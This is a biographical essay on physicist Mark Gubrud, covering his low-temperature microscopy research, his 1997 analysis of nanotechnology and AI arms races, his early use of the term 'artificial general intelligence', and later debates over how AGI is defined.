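# Mark Gubrud: physicist, arms-control scholar and campaigner against autonomous weapons

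## Training, physics research and academic posts

Mark Avrum Gubrud is an American experimental physicist who moved from laboratory work on superconductors to the study of new weapons. In a 1997 paper that warned of arms races, he used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), now the usual name for AI that can do the range of mental work people do. He later argued for a ban on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Much of this later work in arms control concerns verification, meaning how parties to an agreement limiting weapons check that the others are keeping it.

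By 1997 Gubrud was a graduate student at the University of Maryland, College Park, where he completed his doctorate in experimental physics in 2010. In the acknowledgments of his dissertation, *Scanning Tunneling Microscopy at Millikelvin Temperatures* (2010), he thanks friends and colleagues for their help over "(too many) years". No earlier degree appears in the biographical notes that journals and conferences have printed about him.

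### Superconducting qubits

Gubrud's Maryland colleagues wanted to build quantum computers out of electronic circuits. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, while a quantum bit, or qubit, can be both at once. The Maryland physicists made theirs from a Josephson junction, which is two superconductors separated by an insulating layer thin enough for electrons to cross. Gubrud was the second of six authors on a 2001 paper proposing that a single junction, isolated from its surroundings and fed with a current, could serve as a qubit. *Decoherence in a Josephson junction qubit*, by Berkley, Xu and colleagues, reported a resurgence of interest in the device after that proposal.

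Below a certain current, the junction sits in an energy well, where it shows no voltage and can hold only particular energies. The two lowest energy levels serve as the qubit's 0 and 1. The junction eventually tunnels out of the well and produces a voltage, which lets experimenters time the escape. Escape is about 500 times faster from the upper level than from the lower one, so the escape rate jumps when microwaves of the right frequency lift the junction to the upper level. The microwave frequency at which the rate peaks gives the spacing between the levels, and the width of the peak shows how quickly the qubit loses its quantum state.

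Andrew Berkley's team, with Gubrud third of seven authors, used this method to find out why their junctions lost that state sooner than energy loss alone would predict. Their model for the width was

Δω ≈ 1/RC + Γ + 2σ(∂ω/∂I)

Here 1/RC is the rate of energy loss through the circuit, Γ is the rate of tunneling out of the upper level, and the last term is the broadening caused by current noise of size σ, which shifts the resonance frequency. Tunneling dominated at high currents and noise at lower ones. The fit also gave a junction temperature of 60 millikelvin (thousandths of a degree above absolute zero), higher than the refrigerator's base temperature of 20 millikelvin, probably because the junction heated itself. In Gubrud's next project, the object being cooled also differed in temperature from the refrigerator.

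The group's best-known result came out in *Science* in May 2003. In *Entangled Macroscopic Quantum States in Two Superconducting Qubits*, Berkley, Xu and colleagues (2003) connected two junctions through a capacitor, tuned their energy levels with currents, and presented spectroscopic evidence of entanglement, in which neither qubit has a state of its own. The junctions were 0.7 millimetres apart, a thousand times farther than in any earlier solid-state case, according to Dumé (2003) in *Entanglement reaches new lengths*. Gubrud was the fourth of ten authors, and author order is the only guide to what he contributed. According to the University of Maryland's press release, *UM Physicists Take Fundamental Step Toward Quantum Computing* (2003), Fred Wellstood led the team and Berkley, then a graduate student, was the lead author.

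The Maryland paper was an early and important sign of entanglement but not conclusive, and "spectroscopic evidence" was a careful description of it. The energy levels behaved as they should if the qubits were entangled, but the team had not measured the entangled state itself. Three years later, Steffen, Ansmann and colleagues (2006) argued in *Measurement of the Entanglement of Two Superconducting Qubits via State Tomography* that a demonstration requires complete measurement of the states from several angles, and they carried one out. *Entangled Superconducting Qubits* (2006), a blog post, called theirs the first demonstration in that sense, with a match of 0.87 to the intended state, and described earlier results as "consistent with entanglement".

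### The millikelvin microscope

Gubrud's dissertation concerned a different instrument, also built for quantum computing research. In a 2009 talk to the American Physical Society, *Design and construction of a millikelvin scanning tunneling microscopy system*, Gubrud, Barker and colleagues said they intended it for studying superconductors, semiconductors and other materials of interest to that research.

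To use a scanning tunneling microscope, an operator brings a sharp metal tip to within about half a nanometre of a conducting sample and applies a volt or less between them. A few electrons tunnel across the gap, producing a current of roughly 10 to 1,000 picoamperes (trillionths of an ampere). The current shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 for every extra 0.05 nanometres of distance, so a movement far smaller than an atom changes it measurably. As the tip sweeps over the surface, a feedback circuit raises and lowers it to hold the current steady, and the record of those movements is a contour map that shows single atoms. Gubrud notes with some regret that researchers at the US National Bureau of Standards had come close to inventing the instrument more than a decade before Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer announced theirs in 1981, but the bureau saw no compelling use for it and the work soon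 ended. Had it continued, he writes, the age of nanotechnology might have begun ten years sooner.

The same tip can also be used for spectroscopy. If the experimenter holds it over one spot and varies the voltage, the current shows which energies electrons can have there. This requires extreme cold because heat blurs the measured energies, making nearby states merge. Gubrud and his colleagues aimed for about 30 millikelvin in an ultra-high vacuum. Under those conditions, they also wanted to resolve voltages of about 10 microvolts, read currents as low as 10 picoamperes, and keep the distance between tip and sample stable to about 1 picometre, a thousandth of a nanometre, all at the same time.

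Commercial dilution refrigerators, which cool with a mixture of two helium isotopes, can reach 10 millikelvin or less, but it is hard to get the tip and sample close to that temperature. One group put such a microscope in a dilution refrigerator as early as 1989, but it ran at about 300 millikelvin. Later groups reported effective temperatures of 200 to 300 millikelvin, even when thermometers near the sample read much lower.

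Heat leaks are one reason. Every wire from the warm room carries heat inward, and at these temperatures the boundary between two touching parts often resists heat flow more than the parts themselves do, so a component bolted to a cold plate can stay warm. Electrical noise is another, because radio-frequency energy travelling down the wires heats the sample and blurs the spectrum. The pumps that circulate the helium also shake the building and the pipes, and a shift of only 1 picometre changes the current by about two percent.

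Gubrud designed and built the equipment around the microscope: the pumps and plumbing with their vibration isolation, the mount, the wiring of the cold chamber and two kinds of low-temperature filter. He worked directly with Barry Barker, Michael Dreyer, Anita Roychowdhury and Dan Sullivan. To stop vibration from reaching the table through the pumping lines, he planned flexible metal bellows in the shape of an upside-down T and ordered the parts. He then realised that one of the pumps, which draws in gas 240 times a second, would make the pressure in the line fluctuate and push the table up and down. He estimated that a pressure change of a tenth of a pascal would exert more force on the table than a micrometre of shaking transmitted through the bellows. He turned the T on its side, so that the pressure acted on a rigid frame instead, and used the bellows he had already bought.

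He then measured the vibration at the tabletop. With the table resting on the floor, vertical acceleration between 2 and 100 hertz was roughly 1,900 micrometres per second squared. Floating the table on its air supports reduced this to between 126 and 146. The pumps and plumbing added less than a tenth to the total. Gubrud concluded that his isolation was adequate and that the table and the room now set the limit. The readings support that conclusion, though it concerns the plumbing rather than how quiet the laboratory was. He also compared his readings with those from a similar installation at Cornell, where the microscope stood on a three-ton table on a thirty-ton concrete block inside nested acoustic rooms. Vibration there was 100 to 1,000 times lower, which he thought he could not have matched with the setup he started from.

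When Gubrud submitted the dissertation, the microscope was "not yet operational", but the infrastructure was substantially complete and he expected testing to begin within weeks. He acknowledged that a few of the fine wires had already broken, and he called his plan to draw heat out of the microscope through copper cable "dubious". The group had used one component, a magnetically shielded sample holder, in a successful experiment on superconducting loops, for which Sullivan made the samples.

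*A 30 mK, 13.5 T scanning tunneling microscope with two independent tips* (Roychowdhury, Gubrud and colleagues, 2013) describes the finished instrument. Gubrud is the second of seven authors. The microscope ran at a base temperature of 30 to 35 millikelvin and resolved atoms with both tips. The background roughness in the images was 1.75 picometres for one tip and 3.55 for the other. Both figures missed the 1-picometre goal but were well below the atomic bumps, which measured about 8 and 18 picometres. The paper cites Gubrud's dissertation for details of the filters, bellows and bracing.

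The effective temperature was less satisfying, at about 184 millikelvin according to fits to the spectra. This was some five times the temperature of the refrigerator and gave an energy resolution of 16 microelectronvolts, compared with the 10 that would match the target of 10 microvolts. Roychowdhury and colleagues traced the excess to voltage noise, not to poor cooling, and expected that more filtering on the wires that move the tips would reduce it. This bears out Gubrud's forecast that his filtering would be good enough for a first attempt but could be improved. His worry about the copper cable looks less serious in hindsight, as the spectra suggested that the sample itself had cooled to around 100 millikelvin. *Millikelvin scanning tunneling microscope at 20/22 T* (2021) reported a resolution below 8 microelectronvolts for a later instrument and cited the Maryland microscope among earlier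 designs.

### Princeton and North Carolina

Gubrud had changed fields before the microscope paper came out. In a note in April 2013, Arizona State University's College of Law introduced him as a postdoctoral research associate in Princeton University's Program on Science and Global Security, working on robotic and space weapons. In a second note in May, the college added that he belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars who seek limits on military robots, and had previously been an adjunct professor of physics at the University of North Carolina (UNC). Neither note gives dates for the UNC job, but he held it before April 2013.

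Princeton's Program on Science & Global Security began in 1974. Its founders, Frank von Hippel and Harold Feiveson, set out to advance nuclear arms control and end the development and deployment of nuclear weapons, according to Princeton University (2025). Its staff do technical and policy research and train others to do it. The program's website lists work on fissile materials, the key ingredients of nuclear weapons, and on ways to assess whether states are complying with nuclear treaties. A physics doctorate is a normal qualification for joining. Robotic weapons were a less usual subject there, but Gubrud approached them with the program's standard question of how anyone would check compliance. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Security and Arms Control Webinars* for 2013 include his talk on compliance measures for an autonomous weapons convention, as well as Alex Glaser's talk on verifying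 nuclear warheads.

No record gives the dates he started or left. The microscope paper, in a version dated April 23, 2014, still lists Princeton as his current address. A job advertisement from the same month, Princeton University's *Program on Science and Global Security Postdoctoral Research Associate*, offers twelve months with a possible second year. If Gubrud held his post on the same terms, it ended by the spring of 2015.

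After Princeton he returned to UNC as an adjunct professor in its Curriculum on Peace, War and Defense, an interdisciplinary program on conflict and security. The evidence for this is weaker. An undated contributor's note, The New Atlantis' *Mark Gubrud*, describes the UNC post in the present tense and Princeton in the past. A Chinese-language note, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Mark Gubrud*, gives the same account. A banner on that page advertises the January 2025 Doomsday Clock announcement, so the note was online around then, but the *Bulletin* could have written it years earlier.

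UNC's lists leave the question open. A UNC staff page online in September 2025 said that the Curriculum has no permanent faculty of its own and gives adjunct appointments to people from other departments with a continuing interest in its subjects. Gubrud was not on that page, and he is not among the adjuncts in UNC's 2026 catalog entry, *Curriculum in Peace, War, and Defense*. His latest post supported by a dated record is therefore the one at Princeton in spring 2014, and no dated record shows what position he holds now.

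## The 1997 argument about nanotechnology, AI and war

In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), Gubrud considered what would happen if rival states could make weapons very quickly and with almost no human labour. He wrote it for a conference of the Foresight Institute, a California organisation that the engineer K. Eric Drexler had co-founded to prepare society for advanced technologies. Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described molecular assemblers, hypothetical machines that build products, including copies of themselves, by placing molecules precisely. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, recalls that Drexler expected assemblers to build anything without pollution, but also warned that "replicating assemblers and thinking machines" threatened life on Earth. Gubrud asked how the same two technologies would affect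 relations between armed states.

The Foresight Institute held the conference in Palo Alto from November 5 to 8, 1997. Pescovitz counted 325 "enthusiasts" there in a newspaper article that month, *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*. Some of them expected results soon. Zyvex, a seven-month-old company with less than $20 million, planned to build an assembler in under ten years (Foresight Institute, 1997). The Foresight Institute's *Talks and Posters* lists Gubrud's paper as a poster. David Jeremiah, a retired admiral and former vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, had already raised the subject of war at the previous conference, in 1995, in a talk called "Nanotechnology and Global Security" (Kosal, 2010).

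### How a race would begin

Gubrud first criticized Pentagon planning. He thought American planners had drawn the wrong lesson from their quick victory over Iraq in 1991. Iraq was outnumbered, a generation behind in technology and without allies, so planners could learn nothing from the war about a fight between equals.

Gubrud expected several states to master assemblers at about the same time and to be roughly equal in power. In 1997 nobody was racing to build an assembler, because "no one is even close". He thought governments would step in once the goal looked about five years away. Being early would cost far more than being slightly late, so even a country that spent lavishly would gain a lead of only a few years, and it would probably not dare to use that lead against a nuclear power.

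Countries would also have less reason to stay on good terms. If each could make what it needed from local materials, trade would shrink, and so would their shared interest in order. The oceans, Antarctica and space would become worth exploiting, which would give countries more to fight over.

### Doubling every fifteen minutes

Gubrud used two ideas from Cold War strategy to judge how dangerous such a standoff would be. Arms-race stability means that no side gains much by building weapons faster than its rival, and crisis stability means that no side gains much by striking first. He argued that assemblers would destroy both kinds of stability.

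The case against arms-race stability rests on exponential growth. Gubrud supposed that an assembler might copy itself in as little as fifteen minutes. A country would first let its assemblers multiply, then use them to build more specialised machinery, and then use that machinery to make weapons. Each generation a rival lost at the start would leave it at roughly a two-to-one disadvantage. If the doubling time is T and the rival starts late by a delay d, then

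leader's advantage = 2^(d/T)

A side that starts an hour late is four doublings behind, so it is outnumbered sixteen to one. Gubrud thought that even an advantage of a few to one might guarantee a successful surprise attack.

The ratio does not last. Suppose two countries each start with one gram of assemblers and have enough materials and energy to make a million tonnes. Growing from a gram to a million tonnes takes 40 doublings, or ten hours. After five hours the leader has about one tonne and the latecomer about 65 kilograms, and neither amount would win a war. After ten hours the leader has its million tonnes and the latecomer just under 70,000. An hour later the latecomer also has a million tonnes, and the leader has no material left to make more. The danger therefore lies in a short window, from the last few hours of the leader's growth until the latecomer reaches its own limit.

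Gubrud saw that the race would slow when supplies ran low, and he thought that limit might be only hours away. He did not ask whether a government could exploit so brief an advantage. It would have to turn its assemblers into finished weapons, send them to their targets and win, all before its rival finished doing the same. That seems very hard to do with an hour's lead, though more feasible with a day's. A weaker version of his argument still holds. Governments that cannot rule out a decisive lead will want to start early and in secret, whether or not a lead would in fact be decisive. Gubrud called rivals' fear of a large one-sided advantage the most compelling reason to expect a race.

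### Striking first at sea and in orbit

His second argument is about what happens after both sides have built up their forces. He assumed these forces were equal, so the argument does not depend on either side having a head start.

During the Cold War, missile submarines steadied the nuclear standoff because they could hide in the ocean. Gubrud expected enormous numbers of cheap sensors to make them detectable. He pictured the seas filled instead with small weapons from both sides, mixed together at every depth, and a similar mix in orbit around the Earth. An attacker could send a coded order in advance for every weapon to strike its nearest opponent at the same instant. The victim could program its weapons to hit back automatically, but a warning cannot travel faster than light. A light-speed weapon would hit a target one kilometre away in about 3 microseconds, while a warning from 1,000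 kilometres away would take at least 3 milliseconds, a thousand times as long. As each side added weapons, the gaps between opponents would shrink and the advantage of striking first would grow.

The argument is strongest for space, where weapons can fire at or near the speed of light and there is nowhere to hide. It is weaker at national borders, where Gubrud conceded that strike times would not fall towards zero. Even so, a country might suffer enormous damage in the first minutes. The argument also depends on most of the attacker's weapons succeeding on the first shot. If each had an even chance of destroying its target, half the victim's force would survive to retaliate.

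He compared the arrival of assemblers to the thirteen years between the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 and the Cuban Missile Crisis. The worst moment of that period came soon after long-range missiles had cut warning times to minutes, when planners had to assume that a first strike might destroy their bombers on the ground. He expected that with assemblers, too, new weapons would appear faster than governments could adapt to them.

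Gubrud's paper gives arguments both ways on whether nuclear weapons would deter a first strike. He described several ways to weaken nuclear deterrence. Machines built by assemblers could dig deep shelters for a whole population in days. Small interceptors, built in almost any number, could stop some of the missiles in an attack. Insect-sized devices could secretly enter a rival's territory and disable its warheads, and nobody would be sure whether this counted as spying or war.

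But he also explained how a nuclear power could respond. The world had made about 125,000 nuclear explosives since 1945, and he thought the United States alone could build hundreds of thousands with ordinary technology. Assemblers could raise that to millions, and radiation would probably be especially harmful to tiny machines. A much larger arsenal might therefore still deter an attack even if a limited one no longer did. His conclusion that "deterrence will become obsolete" goes further than this analysis supports. He was more justified in writing that it was unclear whether commanders would stay calm in such a confrontation.

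### AI without assemblers

Gubrud believed that artificial general intelligence alone could lead to much the same outcome, even if assemblers proved unworkable, because it could replace people at almost any stage of industrial or military work.

Gubrud argues that people, more than materials or technology, limited the Cold War arms race. Even workers who believe the enemy is evil get tired, go home and make mistakes. They also resist "being herded into senseless wars". Capable AI would not need twenty years of schooling, because its owners could copy it as fast as they could manufacture computers. It could run mines and factories, analyse intelligence and plan battles. A government could then order its entire war machine into action without delay or refusal.

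He added that a fully automated production system can in principle reproduce itself, but much more slowly than assemblers could. That qualification matters more than he allowed. If automated factories took a year to double, a rival that started a month late would be only about 6 percent behind and would have time to notice the buildup and respond. AI without assemblers would therefore not produce the fifteen-minute race. It would still speed up weapons design and planning and remove human reluctance as a brake, regardless of how quickly factories multiply.

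Gubrud also thought the order in which the two technologies arrived mattered. If assemblers came early, the world might have time to get used to the idea of self-replicating factories. If they came with or after advanced AI, AI could help design and apply them, and the step from breakthrough to full deployment would probably be too quick to control.

### What he wanted governments to do

Gubrud's central remedy was openness to inspection. He wrote that the gravest threat was the sheer quantity of weapons, and that countries could verify one another's promises not to mass-produce them or prepare the facilities to do so. He expected people to dismiss a ban on assembler-built weapons as impossible to verify. Under his proposal, each state would let its treaty partners keep monitoring equipment on its territory.

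Gubrud called for completing nuclear disarmament. Although he had just argued that nuclear weapons might stabilize a confrontation, he saw no excuse for living with the risk of annihilation when the major powers had so little to quarrel about. Besides continued disarmament, he thought the most important immediate step was a global treaty against placing or testing destructive devices in orbit and against targeting objects in space from the ground, a subject he returned to later in his career. He also wanted countries to settle who owned the resources of the sea and space before anyone could exploit them. He believed that only an integrated international security system would ultimately be enough, "in effect a single global regime", under which countries would keep their own local laws.

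Gubrud's own numbers make verification harder than he suggested. He expected early assemblers to need vats of fluid, special raw materials and a lot of energy, all of which inspectors could look for. Later ones would draw materials from their surroundings and build whatever facilities they needed. If one gram can become a million tonnes in ten hours, inspectors watching for stockpiles would get a few hours' warning at best, so they would have to find the original gram. His proposal therefore suits early assemblers but is much less convincing for the later ones, which he feared most.

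Gubrud conceded that openness would last only as long as countries did not threaten one another, since a weak agreement would collapse in a serious crisis. He therefore wanted the rules in place early, with a common security system to support them. He also noted that arms control has no natural political supporters except a public frightened of war, and that the public is least frightened when agreement would be easiest.

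### The work with Jürgen Altmann

Gubrud returned to the subject with Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist at Dortmund University. In 2004 they published the article "Anticipating Military Nanotechnology" and the chapter "Military Arms Control and Security Aspects of Nanotechnology" in the book *Discovering the Nanoscale*. The article covers networks of tiny sensors, small flying robots and self-guided missiles. It also notes that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was aiming for computers that could learn and make decisions by themselves in new situations. Gubrud and Altmann thought that reliable and verifiable limits on the more dangerous applications would make every side more secure.

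Altmann called this approach preventive arms control, meaning limits agreed before a weapon is in service. In the June 2004 lecture abstract *Military Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (Altmann, 2004), he pointed out that more than a quarter of the US National Nanotechnology Initiative's money went to military work, while assessments of the technology largely ignored its military uses. He looked ten to twenty years ahead, to smaller computers and sensors, stronger materials and autonomous systems of many sizes. Arms controllers could work on these even if nobody ever built an assembler.

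Gubrud's and Altmann's forecasts differ most on nuclear weapons. In 1997 Gubrud foresaw millions of warheads, while Altmann expected "no marked change" in nuclear weapons in his 2006 book, according to the abstract in the Foresight Institute's *Facing up to military nanotechnology*. Another of Gubrud's reports, "Nanotechnology and the Military: Strategic Issues", has no firm date. In a passage quoted in Nanotechnology Now's *Welcome to the 5th issue of our Premium Newsletter*, he called for attention to strategic issues as well as tactical opportunities.

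Others soon took up the subject. Ibrügger (2005) drafted a report, *The Security Implications of Nanotechnology*, for the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, a body of legislators from NATO countries. According to the Foresight Institute's *Security implications of nanotechnology*, Ibrügger believed that nanoscale sensors would help enforce the bans on chemical and biological weapons. That offers some hope for verification, though not for the weapons Gubrud had in mind. The report also recommended close study of molecular nanotechnology, whose consequences would be extremely grave "if its feasibility is confirmed".

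### Could anyone build an assembler?

The best-known sceptic was Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize and was the keynote speaker at the conference where Gubrud presented his poster. That month he described two problems to Pescovitz, "fat fingers and sticky fingers". A robot hand that places single atoms must have fingers made of atoms, so the fingers are too big for the job, and the atoms they pick up stick to them. Smalley allowed that an assembler might work with a catalyst or enzyme at its fingertip.

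By the time Smalley and Drexler exchanged letters in 2003, Smalley had become harder to satisfy. Drexler replied that assemblers did not need such fingers. They would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, and the atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours throughout. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction and that real control requires something like an enzyme. Known enzymes work only in water, he said, which rules out making silicon, steel and most other materials of modern industry. He suspected that the list of reactions that would work Drexler's way was "very, very short". The Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* reports Drexler's later complaint that no scientist would endorse the claim about water. Nobody had built an assembler, but The New Atlantis (2004) held that nobody had sustained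 a scientific case against Drexler.

Drexler agreed with Gubrud about the stakes but reached the opposite conclusion. In his letters, he wrote that failing to develop molecular manufacturing would amount to unilateral disarmament, and he urged the United States and its allies to press ahead. Gubrud saw this kind of thinking as the start of the arms race.

Smalley also doubted the speed, which bears directly on the fifteen-minute figure. He told Pescovitz that the promise of abundance assumes an assembler fits into a cubic micron. If it takes up a cubic centimetre and handles one atom at a time, making anything will take years. A cubic micron of diamond contains about 180 billion atoms. Drexler expected a million reaction steps a second, so a single arm adding one atom per step would need about two days to build that much. Finishing in fifteen minutes would take some 200 arms working at once,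 or adding atoms in larger pieces. That is not absurd on Drexler's assumptions, but an assembler much bigger than a micron, or one with slower chemistry, would take too long.

Recent experiments have settled a small part of the dispute, mostly in Drexler's favour. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, reversed the usual microscope setup, using tall molecules on a surface as the tips and building on a flat silicon chip held above them. They used it to remove single hydrogen atoms from the chip. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used such molecules to add carbon to the chip, two atoms at a time. They removed the molecule's iodine cap, lined the molecule up with a prepared spot, set the voltage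 to zero and moved the chip closer in steps of 50 picometres until a bond formed. When they pulled the chip back, the carbon stayed on it. This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, in a vacuum at 4 kelvin, with no water. The largest pattern contained 18 carbon atoms.

The companion study bears on Smalley's other complaint, that the wrong reaction would usually occur. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found that one of their molecules deposited carbon on bare silicon only about 54 percent of the time and often removed a silicon atom instead. When they replaced one germanium atom in the molecule with carbon, the new version removed silicon in all 163 attempts. Drexler had said in 2003 that a chemist who got the wrong product should change the reactants, which worked in this case.

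Smalley's short list still has only a handful of reactions, though, all on one kind of surface. The 18-atom pattern is about ten billion times smaller than a cubic micron of diamond. With a 93 percent success rate per step, ten steps in a row succeed only about half the time. None of these devices can copy itself. Kosal wrote in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology* that a class of nanotechnology weapons able to change the balance of power "remains to be realized", and that is still true.

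AI has advanced much further, so the technologies are arriving in the order Gubrud thought more dangerous. Researchers have even begun to use AI to build materials from individual molecules. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that does this. According to Adrien (2026), in *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule*, the system took more than 25 hours to make a single structure with electronic properties chosen in advance, long enough for Gubrud's assemblers to have doubled a hundred times.

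## The term "artificial general intelligence" and his later writing on AI

The arms race Gubrud foresaw in 1997 depended partly on a kind of AI that nobody had built, so he defined it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence.

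### What the definition requires

The comparison with the brain adds least to Gubrud's definition. He pointed out that the parts of a computer already passed signals along a million times faster than neurons do, so speed was hardly a barrier. Complexity is a stranger requirement, because a factory owner could still replace a manager with a fairly simple machine if it did everything the manager does. Gubrud would probably have counted such a machine as artificial general intelligence, because he went on to write that what matters is whether the systems can replace human brains at work.

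The clause about general knowledge rules out machines that do one thing well, such as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could do nothing except play chess. The verb "acquire" means that the system has to learn and not only draw on what its makers put in.

The last clause is the practical test. Gubrud's examples include running a mine and flying an aeroplane, but he did not specify how well the system must do such jobs, how much supervision it may have or how much it may cost.

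Gubrud said explicitly that an artificial general intelligence could be modeled on the brain but did not have to be, and that it needed neither consciousness nor any ability irrelevant to its job. He expected real systems to be only roughly human-like. He did not require independence either, and the automated war machine he feared was dangerous partly because it would obey orders.

### One system, several verdicts

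*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, quotes Gubrud's 1997 definition near the start but omits the words "industrial or military" without marking the cut. Kahn's (2026) Fortune article, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, quotes the same shortened version. The omission makes Gubrud seem to be defining machine intelligence in general, when he was describing a replacement for workers and soldiers.

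Burnell and colleagues propose testing a system on ten mental faculties, among them perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They would give the same unpublished tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education and calculate what share of them the system beats on each faculty. Kahn reads the paper as requiring at least the median score in all ten. Like Gubrud, Burnell and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it. They would also test it together with its built-in tools, which fits Gubrud's picture of an AI wired directly to databases and laboratory equipment.

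*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard for AGI at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It adapts tests that psychologists use on people, divides them into ten areas worth 10 percent each, and reserves the term AGI for a score of 100 percent. OpenAI's 2018 charter, as Kahn recounts, uses an economic standard, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

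OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, shows how far these standards can diverge. The company has much stronger models now, but Hendrycks and colleagues published GPT-5's marks area by area. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 9 out of 10 for general knowledge, 7 for reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and zero for storing new long-term memories. Its total was 57 percent, so it was not AGI by their standard. A system that cannot store such memories could score at most 90 percent.

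Under OpenAI's charter, it would take evidence from workplaces to show that GPT-5 is an artificial general intelligence, because it would have to outperform people at most paid work with little supervision. An exam could not settle the question. In conversation, many people use a looser standard, and GPT-5 easily meets it by beating an educated adult at many mental tasks.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, found much the same split in a wider comparison, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on human psychological tests, on how efficiently a system learns new skills, or on graded levels of ability, and the result was undecided under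 economic definitions. Aguilera Briones worked alone in choosing and scoring the definitions, so another scorer might place some of them differently.

GPT-5 also falls short of Gubrud's definition, but for different reasons. It could reason with general knowledge, but a system that stores nothing new can hardly be said to acquire it, and managing a mine requires remembering what happened on previous days. With better memory, a system might meet Gubrud's definition before it met that of Hendrycks and colleagues, whose hearing tests include keeping a musical beat. A system that could run factories and plan battles but had no sense of rhythm would meet only Gubrud's definition. A system could also score 100 percent on their tests and still not meet his, because they deliberately leave out specialised job skills such as running a mine.

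Some definitions of AGI have little to do with either approach. Kahn cites a report that a 2023 contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said "I think we've achieved AGI" after an interviewer proposed testing for it by whether AI could build a company worth $1 billion. In the same conversation, he said there was zero chance of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia.

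### Who coined the term

Gubrud's 1997 use of "artificial general intelligence" is the earliest known. Burnell and colleagues credit him with it, and their attribution carries some weight because one of them is Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and the other main claimant. It is still not known whether anyone used the phrase earlier. Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who did most to spread it, has asked his readers for earlier examples. Psychologists already used the term "general intelligence", so adding "artificial" was a small step.

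Legg appears to have reinvented the phrase. Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities. Their working title was "Real AI", but Goertzel thought it too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. He disliked "strong AI" because it made existing systems sound weak and because philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. Legg, a former employee of his, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues date his proposal to 2001.

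Goertzel was less certain in an interview clip, AI Podcast's *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, where he attributed the suggestion to "either" Legg or Peter Voss, who runs an AI company in California. He thought both men might believe they had invented the term. Another colleague, Pei Wang, preferred "general artificial intelligence". Legg's claim is better supported, since Goertzel's written account credits him without qualification and a paper he co-wrote also credits Legg. But the name came out of a group discussion, and people often remember those differently.

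Burnell and colleagues say that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. But Goertzel was asking acquaintances from the transhumanist movement, which hopes to use technology to overcome human biological limits, and by 2003 Gubrud had spent years arguing with transhumanists, so somebody could have picked up the phrase and passed it on without remembering its source. There is no evidence that this happened, and the definitions suggest separate inventions. Goertzel's book asked for "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", neither of which Gubrud wanted or needed.

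Goertzel says he learned of the 1997 paper only after the book was out. In his written account someone else told him about it, while in the interview he says Gubrud himself came up and told him, though both could be true. He dates their first meeting to the "Second AGI Conference in 2010", which seems to be a mistake, because the second conference was in Arlington, Virginia, in 2009 and the third was in Switzerland in 2010. The 2009 conference is more likely, since Arlington is close to where both men worked.

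Gubrud's paper was soon forgotten, and it was Goertzel, Legg and then the AI companies who made the term popular. Goertzel used it for the book and in his later work. Kahn reports that Legg put it on the front page of DeepMind's first business plan in 2010. OpenAI adopted it in its founding principles in 2015.

### Uploading and transhumanism

Gubrud's 1997 paper also mentioned the more distant prospect of AI that could improve itself. Some writers argued that people would then have to become something more than human or live under the control of their machines. Gubrud replied that he was more frightened of a superhuman technology at war with itself. He later more directly challenged the idea of leaving humanity behind. The New Atlantis lists his own blog, 1.0 Human, and his contributions to the magazine's Futurisms blog.

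In a Futurisms guest post published by The New Atlantis in June 2010, Gubrud mainly criticized mind uploading, the proposal to scan a brain in fine detail and run it as a computer program so that the person lives on in the machine. He accepted that such a program might be possible but denied that the person would be in it.

The program is a new object that works like the old brain, so it is a copy. No physical part moves from the brain to the computer, so anyone who says the person has moved must name something else that did. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who championed uploading, answered that what survives is a "pattern" and a "process". The inventor Ray Kurzweil also spoke of a pattern. Gubrud objected that these words were being used as "soul" once was, even though transhumanists generally say they believe in nothing supernatural. Any plausible scan would also require taking the brain apart,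 so the person would die and a copy would wake up.

Moravec had tried to get around this with a thought experiment in which a robot surgeon replaces the brain's neurons with simulated ones, a few at a time. The patient notices no difference at any stage, and by the end the skull is empty and the mind is in the machine. Gubrud answered that noticing no difference proves nothing, since the victim of a bomb that destroyed the brain faster than nerve signals travel would notice nothing either.

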